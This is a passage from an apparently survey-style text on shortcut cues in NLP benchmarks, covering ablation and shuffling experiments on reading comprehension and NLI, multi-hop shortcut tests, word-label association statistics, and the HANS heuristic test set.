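| Recognising the question's words | Keep only "who", "how" and the like | 15.2 | 15.0 | 56.7% | 53.2% |
| Recognising content words | Remove them from the passage | 17.4 | 7.8 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| Recognising function words | Remove them from the passage | 80.7 | 56.2 | 62.0% | 89.2% |
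| Knowing the vocabulary | Replace each word with its part of speech and a number | 61.2 | 16.8 | 26.1% | 47.4% |
| Using the whole passage | Keep only the sentences most similar to the question | 68.5 | 16.9 | 52.1% | 69.6% |
| Recognising word order | Shuffle all words in the passage | 35.9 | 23.6 | 51.7% | 61.6% |
| Understanding sentence structure | Shuffle the words within each sentence | 62.1 | 43.1 | 59.7% | 78.5% |
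| Relating sentences to each other | Shuffle the order of the sentences | 90.3 | 53.7 | 66.8% | 95.4% |
| Arithmetic | Replace numbers with random ones | 89.5 | 60.0 | 67.8% | 97.2% |
| Logic | Remove "not", "every", "if" and the like | 91.0 | 62.1 | 67.7% | 98.7% |
| Resolving pronouns | Remove pronouns | 91.2 | 63.4 | 68.3% | 99.1% |
| Reasoning about causes | Remove "because", "therefore" and the like | 91.2 | 63.3 | 68.2% | 99.6% |

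The vocabulary result for SQuAD is the most surprising. One question asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared in Lourdes in 1858. After the replacement, the saint's name in the passage was three numbered nouns, and BERT still chose them as the answer. It could do so by matching the pattern of numbers around them with the pattern in the question. On RACE, the same ablation reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, since the options often share few words with the passage.

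Removing logical words, pronouns or causal words made almost no difference to BERT's performance. Few of the questions it could answer therefore depended on those words, which fits the manual analysis that found negation relevant to only five of 300 items. The result does not show that BERT understood such words.

For multiple-choice datasets, the last column understates how much the ablations hurt performance. BERT kept 75% of its RACE score when the passage was completely shuffled, but it got 41.0% of the questions right with no passage. The intact passage adds 27.8 points to that no-passage score, and the shuffled passage adds 10.7, or 38% as much. A passage reduced to function words adds only 2.2 points. The paper compares the function-word score with the 25% expected from guessing, which makes function words seem far more informative.

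In the span datasets, shuffling may also have created a new cue. To keep the answer intact, the researchers cut the text into segments as long as the answer and shuffled those. If the answer has three words, the text breaks every three words, so a model trained on such passages could learn the answer's length and where it may begin. This might be why BERT scored 66.8 on HotpotQA after training on shuffled sentences, three points more than with normal text.

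### Shuffled sentences in NLI

In *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018) trained two neural networks, ESIM and DR-BiLSTM, on premises and hypotheses with their words in random order, then tested them on normal sentences. They also built versions of the networks without recurrent layers, the components that process words in sequence.

| Network | Test set | Normal training | Shuffled training | No recurrent layers |
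|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | SNLI | 88.2% | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| DR-BiLSTM | SNLI | 88.3% | 86.9% | 82.8% |
| ESIM | MultiNLI, matched | 76.2% | 73.7% | 69.0% |
| DR-BiLSTM | MultiNLI, matched | 76.9% | 73.3% | 70.1% |

A network trained only on shuffled sentences can learn little about how word order affects meaning, yet it lost just over one point on SNLI and up to about four on MultiNLI. Ordinary test scores therefore can't distinguish a model that understands sentence structure from one that mostly compares words. Nie and colleagues proposed testing models on items where a classifier based on words alone confidently chooses a wrong label. Networks that process sentences in order did better on those items than networks that ignore order.

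In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested whether normally trained models use word order. They shuffled the words of each premise and hypothesis 100 times, each time leaving no word in its original position. One premise became "restaurants and use feet of fashionable lie the in Boats within bars daily". Its hypothesis, that there are boats close to bars and restaurants, was scrambled too, and RoBERTa still correctly labelled the pair as entailment.

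The paper's best-known figure is that for 98.7% of MultiNLI items, RoBERTa gave the official label for at least one of the 100 shuffled versions. This is weak evidence. A model that guessed independently each time would get at least one version right with probability

1 − (2/3)^100,

which is almost exactly 1. The average is more informative. Among items that RoBERTa had originally classified correctly, it gave the same label for 70.7% of the shuffled versions. A model that ignored order completely would reach 100%, and one that guessed would reach 33%. Including the items it had originally got wrong, its accuracy on shuffled pairs was about two thirds, compared with 91% on normal ones. RoBERTa evidently relied more on the words than on their order, but the order still mattered. InferSent, an older network, kept its correct label in 84.2% of cases.

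Two NLI experts got 58% and 38% of 200 shuffled pairs right. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models behave unlike people, but they had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa classified correctly, so its score on this sample was 100% by design. The right label for a scrambled pair is also unclear. If scrambled sentences have no meaning, "neutral" is a reasonable answer for every pair.

Further training changed this behaviour easily. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled pairs. The share of items with at least one correctly labelled scramble fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, about what a model would get by giving every scrambled pair the same label, and accuracy on normal pairs did not fall. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, also made models more sensitive to order by training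 them to label scrambled text as invalid. The models could thus detect scrambling, which is easier than working out who did what to whom, but ordinary training did not reward responding to it.

### Models that cannot combine passages

Multi-hop questions should require a reader to connect facts from several places. Each HotpotQA question comes with two paragraphs that contain the necessary facts and eight distractors. Schlegel and colleagues point out that the earlier question about the city near Marietta Air Force Station, though it looks multi-hop, reduces to "What is the 2010 population?", which a reader can answer without the passage about the station.

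To estimate how many questions need only one sentence, Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a network that scores every sentence separately and picks the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked a correct sentence for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. On WikiHop, another multi-hop dataset, the figures were 66.1% and 6.5%. These percentages somewhat overestimate the share of such questions, because finding the sentence is easier than giving the answer, especially when one sentence contains several candidates.

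Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, required their version of BERT to give a full answer. It processed each of the ten paragraphs alone and returned the answer from the paragraph it scored as most likely to contain one. Its F1 score was 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best published system at the time. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. Only one paragraph describes an animal, the bonobo, so the question can be answered without the paragraph about the reserve.

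Min and colleagues also classified 100 "bridge" questions, in which one paragraph identifies something that the other describes. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 were easy because the distractors were weak, as in the bonobo example, 26 contained redundant conditions, and 8 asked for a single fact. The other 4 had faulty answers. Many of HotpotQA's comparison questions, such as which of two writers was born first, did require both paragraphs, and the restricted model did little better than chance on them.

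When Min and colleagues replaced the distractors with paragraphs more likely to mislead their model, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but training on similar paragraphs raised it to 60.1. The score therefore fell mostly because the distractors were unfamiliar, and a model could still do well without combining paragraphs.

### Testing for disconnected reasoning

A restricted model shows that a shortcut exists, but says little about models that can combine paragraphs. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, designed a test that works with any model. They define disconnected reasoning as reaching the answer from separate subsets of the facts without using one fact to select or interpret another. For a question with two necessary facts, the test works as follows:

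1. Remove the first fact from the context and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Restore the first fact, remove the second, and record the same things.
3. Take the more confident of the two answers. If it is correct, the model was able to answer without connecting the facts.

The researchers divide a question's n necessary facts into two groups in every possible way, which gives 2^(n−1) − 1 divisions. They count the question as solvable by disconnected reasoning if any division works. A question's disconnected score can't exceed its score with the full context.

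XLNet, a language model from 2019, had an F1 score of 71.9 on HotpotQA. By this test, disconnected reasoning could account for 54.4 points, leaving 17.5 for connecting facts. A much simpler network had about the same remainder, so Trivedi and colleagues attribute most of the apparent progress on HotpotQA to better disconnected reasoning. The results hardly changed when the researchers first trained XLNet on 1% or 5% of the test's own data, which suggests that unfamiliarity with incomplete contexts did not cause them. As a further check, a model restricted to one paragraph at a time scored almost the same on the original questions and in the test, as expected of a model that cannot connect facts across paragraphs.

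The 54.4 points still measure what XLNet could do without connecting facts, not what it did when both facts were present. In the study by Min and colleagues, people scored 87.4 on bridge questions with all ten paragraphs, and a separate group scored 82.1 without one of the two necessary paragraphs. By the test's logic, at most about five points of the human score would require connecting paragraphs, but that doesn't mean people cannot connect them. The test is therefore better evidence about HotpotQA than about XLNet's abilities.

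### Deleting evidence from current models

*MuSiQue* (2021) responded to these problems by composing multi-hop questions from single-hop ones, using the answer to one question to form the next, and keeping those that seemed to require every step. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works with three recent language models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max. They took questions that a model answered correctly, deleted the evidence for one step at a time, and measured how often the deletion prevented a correct answer. As a control, they deleted irrelevant text of similar length.

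| Measure | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, full text | 87.4% | 81.2% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy, irrelevant text deleted (control) | 87.3% | 81.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy, one step deleted | 65.4% | 69.7% | 74.5% |
| Deletions of a step that prevented a correct answer | 27.4% | 16.6% | 17.0% |

Even on MuSiQue, the models found the answer after nearly three quarters of the deletions. Some of these answers may come from memory, because the questions are about real people and places. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, describes a study in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three when direct factual associations were unavailable.

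Tao and colleagues therefore rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions with invented names and added complete paths to wrong answers. In one example, a man's son wrote a manuscript that is in one museum, and his nephew wrote another that is in a different museum, so the reader can't just look for a museum and has to know which relative the question means. On the rebuilt questions, 94.4% of deletions prevented a correct answer, while the models answered 68.5% to 83.5% correctly with the full text. Current models can evidently use every step of a chain when they have to, so their success on the original questions is due more to the benchmark than to an inability to use every step. About two thirds of their wrong answers on the full rebuilt text were the ends of the planted paths.

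### Can a model restore what was removed?

An ablation is informative only if it removes the intended information. Readers can often guess missing function words from the remaining words, and a model might do the same. Sugawara and colleagues checked 20 questions each from SQuAD and RACE. Their annotators could guess missing function words near the answer in 11 of the SQuAD questions and 3 of the RACE questions, but never needed those words to answer. The annotators could almost never restore shuffled text. These results are reassuring, although finding no question that required the missing words in a sample of 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%.

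Models may also be able to restore text that people cannot. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) scrambled the letters within words, and GPT-4 reduced the number of edits needed to recover the original text by 95%. *Word Form Matters* (2025) found that language models' internal representations of scrambled words gradually become more similar to those of the intact words across layers. A model that answers correctly on scrambled text may have repaired it first, so its success doesn't show that spelling is irrelevant to the task.

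There is less evidence that models repair word order. Sinha and colleagues found that RoBERTa more often labelled a scrambled pair correctly if the parts of speech next to each word were typical for that word, which suggests partial reconstruction. But *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) suggests otherwise. It measured how similarly two language models represent the same sentence internally. Similarity was 0.47 for intact sentences, 0.44 if one model received a paraphrase, and 0.22 if it received the words in random order. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer, but the gap between intact and scrambled sentences grew through the middle layers, when it should have shrunk if the models had restored the original order.

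Understanding may not require reconstructing the exact original order. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) scrambled 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and asked twelve language models for the original order and the meaning. Without step-by-step reasoning, no model restored more than about 31% of the expressions, though the models often explained the meaning correctly. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 restored 62%. However, a model may know such an expression as a unit, so recognising its characters could be enough to recall the meaning, which would not work for a new sentence.

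A model trained on damaged text may learn a solution that a normally trained model doesn't use. When Sugawara and colleagues shuffled the training passages as well as the test passages, BERT kept 80.1% of its original score on average, compared with 61.6% when they shuffled only the test passages. Many questions are therefore solvable without normal word order, unless the shuffling created new cues, but the higher score isn't evidence of how an ordinary BERT answers them. The same limitation applies to the networks that Nie and colleagues trained on shuffled sentences, so they also tested normally trained networks on pairs whose hypothesis was the premise with subject and object exchanged. The normally trained ESIM ignored word order here too, labelling 96.4% of these pairs as entailment, whereas people judged 84% to be contradictions.

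Newer models can also tolerate scrambling in some tasks. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the words in worked solutions to competition mathematics problems and gave the results to reasoning models. The models still reached 62% to 90% accuracy, compared with at most 3% when random words replaced the originals. However, extracting an answer from a finished solution may require much less grammar than deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

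## Counting which words predict the label

A model that answers correctly without the premise, or with its words in random order, must be relying on something else in the input. The model's score doesn't show what that is, but counting words often does. Researchers count how often each word in the hypotheses occurs with each label and look for words that occur disproportionately with one label. This requires no training and produces a list of specific cues that others can check.

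### Measures of association

The simplest measure is the conditional probability of a label given a word:

p(label | word) = hypotheses with the word and the label / hypotheses with the word

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))] = log [p(label | word) / p(label)]

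Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is 0 if the word and the label are unrelated. If the labels are equally common, PMI ranks words for a given label in the same order as p(label | word). Both measures overrate rare words. For example, a word that occurs only once has a p(label | word) of 1 for the label it occurs with. To avoid this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to each word-label count, which moves p(label | word) for rare words toward an even split across the labels.

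Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, used two measures for items with two answer options. Both are based on the items in which a word occurs in exactly one option. The word's productivity is the share of these items in which the option with the word is correct, and its coverage is the number of these items divided by the total number of items. With m options, a word is useful if its productivity exceeds 1/m. For NLI hypotheses, the equivalents are p(label | word) and the share of hypotheses that contain the word.

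Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, combined strength and frequency in a single test:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed p(label | word), p₀ is the value expected if the word and label are not associated (1/3 for three labels), and n is the number of times the word occurs.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 hypotheses, divided evenly among the three labels, and consider three words in it.

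| | "no" | "for" | "xylophone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses with the word | 1,000 | 20,000 | 4 |
| Most frequent label | contradiction (760) | neutral (9,000) | entailment (4) |
| p(label \| word), or productivity | 0.76 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Coverage | 1% | 20% | 0.004% |
| PMI (natural logarithm) | 0.82 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| PMI after adding 100 to each count | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| z | 28.6 | 35.0 | 2.8 |
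| Gain in accuracy over guessing | 0.43 points | 2.33 points | 0.003 points |

The last row is coverage × (p − 1/3), the accuracy a model gains by using the word where it occurs and guessing everywhere else. "Xylophone" always appears with the same label, but it would add almost nothing because it occurs only four times, and the pattern may be due to chance. An unrelated word that occurs four times has a 3 × (1/3)⁴, or about 3.7%, chance of having the same label every time, so a dataset with 5,000 such words would contain about 185 that look like perfect cues. "For" predicts its label much less reliably than "no", but a model would gain more from it because it is more common.

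Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI. To limit false alarms, they divided their permitted error rate of 1% by the number of words, so z must exceed about 5. "Xylophone" fails this test. However, z measures the strength of the evidence for an association, not the size of the association, so a word with 100,000 occurrences would pass with a p of just 34.1%.

The number of words that pass also depends on the size of the dataset. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of a biased writer. They assume that two labels are equally common and that the writer discards each example pairing a certain word with the second label with probability r. The probability of the first label given the word is then 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.1, this is 52.6%, however much data the writer produces. But z rises from about 1.7 with 1,000 occurrences of the word to about 5.3 with 10,000,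 so a slight bias that is not significant in a small dataset can become significant in a large one.

*CKBP v2* (2023), which introduces a dataset of plausible and implausible commonsense statements, reports 83 significant words out of 3,852 and calls this relatively few. But words that occurred fewer than 20 times could not count as significant, so the share among the remaining words may be higher.

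### Cues in SNLI and MultiNLI

Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words in both datasets by smoothed PMI. The table shows some of the top words for each label, with the percentage of that label's training hypotheses that contain each one.

| Dataset | Label | Words |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | contradiction | "sleeping" 3.2%, "cat" 1.3%, "no" 1.2%, "nobody" 0.1% |
| SNLI | entailment | "outside" 8.0% |
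| MultiNLI | contradiction | "no" 7.6%, "never" 5.0%, "nothing" 1.4% |
| MultiNLI | neutral | "because" 4.1%, "many" 2.2%, "popular" 0.7% |
| MultiNLI | entailment | "something" 0.9%, "sometimes" 0.2% |

Most of these words fit the writing strategies that Gururangan and colleagues inferred. Entailed hypotheses in SNLI are also more likely to contain generic nouns such as "animal" and "instrument", and vague quantities such as "at least" in place of exact numbers. Neutral ones are more likely to contain modifiers such as "tall" and "sad". The word "cat" probably indicates contradiction because so many of the photos show dogs.

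Individually, these words are too rare to explain why a classifier can label two thirds of SNLI from the hypotheses alone. The five top-ranked words for contradiction cover at most 6.2% of the contradictions in SNLI and 18.2% of those in MultiNLI. Most of the classifier's success must come from many weaker cues, which the z-statistic is better at finding. In SNLI, the words with the highest z for "neutral" are "for" and "to", which often introduce a purpose and are far too common to have an extreme PMI.

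Sentence length is another cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. The short entailments are consistent with annotators' habit of leaving out details from the premise. Length is less informative in MultiNLI, perhaps because its premises come from more varied sources.

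To test whether models learn such associations, Gardner and colleagues gave single words as inputs to ALBERT, a language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 with the lowest. On average, ALBERT gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For entailment in RTE, which has far less training data, the difference for a similar model was only 2.2 points. As the researchers acknowledge, a single word is a very unnatural input, so the test shows which words the model associates with a label but not how much those associations affect its predictions on full sentence pairs.

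The same counts can show whether a different way of collecting data leaves fewer cues. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compares several procedures on about 3,000 training examples each. The one modelled on MultiNLI produced similar negations and adverbs. Two others paired similar sentences automatically, so workers only had to label them, and these showed weaker associations between words and labels. But the paired sentences shared many words, which can itself be a cue.

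*IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, includes hypotheses written by laypeople and by experts. The three top-ranked words in the lay data were all negations, compared with one of the top three in the expert data. The experts may have left other cues, as the physicians who wrote MedNLI did.

### The word "not" in a test of argument

Niven and Kao developed their measures to explain a suspiciously good result on a benchmark introduced in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2017). Each item has a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants, which are unstated assumptions linking the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The incorrect one is that all other search engines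 redirect to Google, which would turn the reason into an argument against the claim.

Niven and Kao trained BERT on the 1,210 training items 20 times, with different random starting points. The best run reached 77.0% accuracy and the median was 71.2%, compared with 50% for guessing and an average of 79.8% for untrained people. Scores this high surprised them, because the task requires knowledge that the items don't supply, such as what a monopoly is.

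The strongest single cue they found was the word "not":

| Part of the data | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 65% | 66% |
| Validation | 62% | 44% |
| Test | 52% | 77% |

A model that chose the warrant with "not" and otherwise guessed would get about 60% of the training items right. On the test set, it would get only

0.77 × 0.52 + 0.23 × 0.50 ≈ 51.5%.

"Not" alone therefore cannot explain BERT's score. Niven and Kao also found weaker cues, including single words such as "is", "do" and "are" and word pairs such as "will not". BERT relied less on "not" than two simpler models, so it had apparently learned when to use other cues instead.

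BERT's best run reached 71.2% accuracy when given only the two warrants, 75.0% with the reason added, and 73.2% with the claim added instead. Niven and Kao add these gains of about four and two points to the 71% and conclude that cues account for the full 77%. This sum is not convincing, because it combines the best of 20 runs from different experiments. Median accuracy fell from 67.5% with the warrants alone to 57.4% with the reason added and 50.3% with the claim added.

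Their next experiment provides stronger evidence. For every item, they added a copy with the claim negated and the other warrant correct. In the copy of the example, the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is now correct once and incorrect once, so a model that ignores the claim must score 50%. BERT's best accuracy fell from 77.0% to 53.3%, and its median accuracy fell to 50.5%.

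The paper is inconsistent about the training data for this test. The text describes training on the original items, but a table caption mentions balanced ones. A footnote fits the text better, because it reports that training on the negated items did lead to accuracy above chance, which Niven and Kao attribute to cues that involve both claim and warrant. They conclude that BERT learned nothing about argument comprehension. That fairly describes the models they trained, but not what BERT could learn from more or better data.

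Habernal and colleagues had already applied the same method, but only to the training set. Their neural networks' accuracy fell to chance, which they took as a sign that the task could not be solved by looking at words and phrases. A balanced test set was needed to show that BERT had been looking at little more than these.

### Positions in reading comprehension

SQuAD has no fixed labels to count words against because its answers are spans of text, but some other reading-comprehension benchmarks do. Every answer in BoolQ is yes or no, and Gardner and colleagues found many words in its questions that were significantly associated with one answer, mostly "yes". However, they compared each word with an even split between "yes" and "no", so an overall surplus of "yes" answers could explain part of the result.

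For SQuAD, a researcher can count answer positions instead. *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that the answer is in the first sentence of the passage for 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions, or 32%. The share in the development set is 34%. If every passage had five sentences and the answers were spread evenly across them, the share would be 20%.

Ko and colleagues tested whether models could learn such a cue by training three of them only on questions whose answer was in the first sentence. As a control, they trained the same models on the same number of randomly chosen questions. The table shows F1 scores on the development set.

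| Model | Random training questions | First-sentence answers only |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.5 | 27.9 |
| BERT | 85.1 | 37.5 |
| XLNet | 88.3 | 45.3 |

After the biased training, BERT scored 85.8 on development questions with the answer in the first sentence and 12.1 on the rest. Ko and colleagues recovered most of the loss by shuffling the sentences in the training passages (81.9) or cutting each passage to its first sentence (81.2). Evidently BERT could learn well enough from the biased questions, and the fixed position of the answers caused the loss.

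This experiment shows how easily a model can learn a positional cue, but it doesn't show that models trained on the full SQuAD dataset rely on one. BERT trained on the full dataset scored 88.7 when the answer was in the first sentence and 88.6 when it wasn't. The moderate imbalance in SQuAD therefore seems to have done little harm.

The effect also varies by dataset. On NewsQA, training on questions answered in the first sentence gave an F1 of 28.0, compared with 56.2 for the same number of questions answered later. On Natural Questions, which uses real Google searches, training on first-sentence answers gave the higher F1, 56.8 compared with 49.6. All of these models predict where an answer starts and ends in the text. Ko and colleagues expected models that write their answers, as current language models do, to be less affected, but did not test this.

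### Should a single word predict the label?

Gardner and colleagues base their test on a strict definition of "spurious". They argue that in a task meant to require language understanding, no single feature should be informative by itself. For every word,

p(label | word) = 1 / number of labels.

"Competency Problems: On Finding and Removing Artifacts in Language Data" defines a competency problem as a task in which no single word should, by itself, give information about the label. Its main example is "amazing", which usually indicates a positive film review. Someone who only wants to sort reviews should use that correlation. But a competent reader knows that "amazing" can also be negated or sarcastic, so a model that relies on the word alone hasn't demonstrated understanding. By this definition, every word that reliably predicts a label is a spurious cue, even if the connection seems reasonable.

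Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, extend the argument to combinations of words. They imagine a training set of four reviews, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". One could also balance pairs of words, then groups of three, and so on. But once every combination up to the length of the longest text is balanced, the text no longer predicts the label, and a model can learn nothing from the data. Some correlations must therefore remain, and the strict definition doesn't determine which are acceptable.

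Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the test should be whether changing the word would change the label. Suppose restaurant reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 80% of reviews that mention pizza are positive. "Pizza" then predicts the label, but replacing it with "sushi" in a review would not change the reviewer's opinion. A word can also affect the label without predicting it. If "is delicious", "isn't delicious", "is disappointing" and "isn't disappointing" are equally common, each of the four words occurs equally often in positive and negative reviews. Every z is 0, yet swapping any one of them for its opposite reverses the meaning. The code words that Feng and colleagues hid in SNLI had the same structure.

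Eisenstein adds that ordinary text would almost never meet the strict condition, even without biased writers, because people don't negate half of what they write. A word that predicts the label is therefore not necessarily a defect. A cue is harmful if it predicts the label but changing the cue would not change the label. Finding such cues requires knowledge of the task.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this idea into a condition on models. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if some irrelevant property Z, such as a film's genre, had the value z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

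f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Usually nobody can observe both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that can be checked on ordinary data and that depend on how the data came about. If a film's rating shaped the wording of the review, an invariant model's predictions should be unrelated to genre among reviews with the same rating. If instead the text led to the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the predictions may have to be unrelated to the irrelevant property across all reviews. A model can meet these conditions without being fully invariant. NLI is hard to assign to either case, because SNLI's workers received the label before they wrote, while a reader works out the label from the text. Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge which properties are irrelevant.

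Negation is the hardest case for both sides. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, consider the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". This is a contradiction, but without "not" it would no longer be one, so a model has to use the word. They distinguish two probabilities:

- **Necessity:** how likely the label is to change if the word is replaced by another that fits the context.
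- **Sufficiency:** how likely the label is to appear if the word is added to an example that has neither.

In NLI, "not" often has high necessity for contradiction but low sufficiency. A director's name in a film review has little of either. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as 1 minus sufficiency. They admit that this makes almost every feature somewhat spurious, which is close to Gardner and colleagues' view. But they also draw a practical distinction that the strict definition lacks, between features a model should ignore, such as the director's name, and features it should combine with the rest of the sentence, such as "not".

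Word counts can't make this distinction, because "no" may predict contradiction both through its meaning and because hurried workers relied on it. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) note in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* that negation is associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. That is a good reason to distrust the correlation, whichever definition one prefers. But a correlation can be dependable without a direct causal link. Bell and Wang's example is the tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the moon.

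### Searching for cues automatically

Word lists miss cues that involve several words, both sentences, or the form of the text. A simple extension is to score pairs of neighbouring words. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Jaimes (2025) did this for SNLI with a version of mutual information that gives more weight to frequent pairs.

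Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, use language models to propose the features. They took 5,000 examples from MultiNLI and proceeded in four steps:

1. A language model reads batches of examples without labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any sentence pair.
2. Software checks and repairs the programs and merges near-duplicates. This reduced 625 suggestions to 172.
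3. A statistical test looks for patterns associated with a label in one part of the data and repeats the test on the other part. Further filters and a ranking left ten patterns.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label. If the trained classifier then gives the associated label a clearly lower probability, the classifier was using the pattern.

The table shows five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent. For "no" in the invented table, it is about 6.5. Coverage is the share of the label's examples that contain the pattern.

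| Pattern | Label | p(label \| pattern) | Coverage | Odds ratio | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large word overlap between the sentences | entailment | 54% | 38.7% | 3.2 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 53% | 31.6% | 2.9 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 60% | 9.1% | 3.3 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 72% | 4.2% | 5.4 | BERT |
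| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 83% | 1.0% | 10.0 | neither |

BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio was the only one that neither model was found to use. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. The conclusion is plausible, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, about as much as for some of the patterns that BERT did use. The pattern is rare, so the test may have had too few examples to detect an effect.

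Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment on film reviews is more persuasive, and it is relevant to the dispute about "amazing". Their search found words, such as "excellent" and "stupid", that predicted a review's sentiment with more than 80% precision on average. When GPT-4o removed these words but kept the sentiment, BERT's predictions hardly changed, and none of the 13 patterns tested had a significant effect. BERT therefore did not depend on any particular one of these words, even though they predict the label. Ravuru and Srivastava ran this experiment only once, on one type of model.

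In a check of 100 accepted edits from the fourth step, 94 kept the correct label. But when an example contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so the measured effect of each pattern may be too large. The search also can't find cues that are hard to express as a short program, such as topic or style.

Sparse autoencoders might also help detect spurious correlations. They break down a language model's internal activity into features that often correspond to a recognisable property of the text, and a second language model then describes each feature in words. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses such features to find signs of machine-written text. It also cites earlier work in which the feature "mentions being surprised or shocked" predicted how much attention a news item received. Neither application involves NLI, but the procedure needs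 only texts and labels, so researchers could run it on the hypotheses of an NLI dataset.

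## Test cases built against a suspected rule of thumb

Once word counts or an automated search have suggested a cue, researchers can test whether a model follows it as a rule by writing items on which the rule gives the wrong answer. Such a rule is a heuristic: it works on most of a dataset but is invalid in general. The method has four steps:

1. State the heuristic so precisely that a program could apply it.
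2. Count how often it gives the right answer in the training data, to check that a model had a reason to learn it.
3. Generate items on which the heuristic gives the wrong answer, and similar items on which it gives the right one.
4. Compare the model's accuracy on the two groups.

A model that follows the heuristic will be right on nearly all the cases where the heuristic gives the correct answer and wrong on nearly all the cases where it doesn't. If the model's errors have some other cause, they should appear in both groups.

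The first step, suspecting a particular rule, often depends on a person's insight. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes an automatic search for heuristics in models trained on MultiNLI. In five runs, the search never found word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis, the best-known candidate. It used a language model to read the pairs and counted words in single sentences, but neither method captured the relation between the two sentences. Ravuru and Srivastava's search did find word overlap, because its patterns could cover both sentences.

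### The three heuristics in HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, used this method to build HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set for detecting three heuristics. A model that follows one of these heuristics answers "entailment" whenever a certain condition is met.

| Heuristic | Condition on the hypothesis | Pair where "entailment" is right | Pair where it is wrong |
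|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | All its words occur in the premise | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" / "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | It is an unbroken string of words from the premise | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" / "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" |
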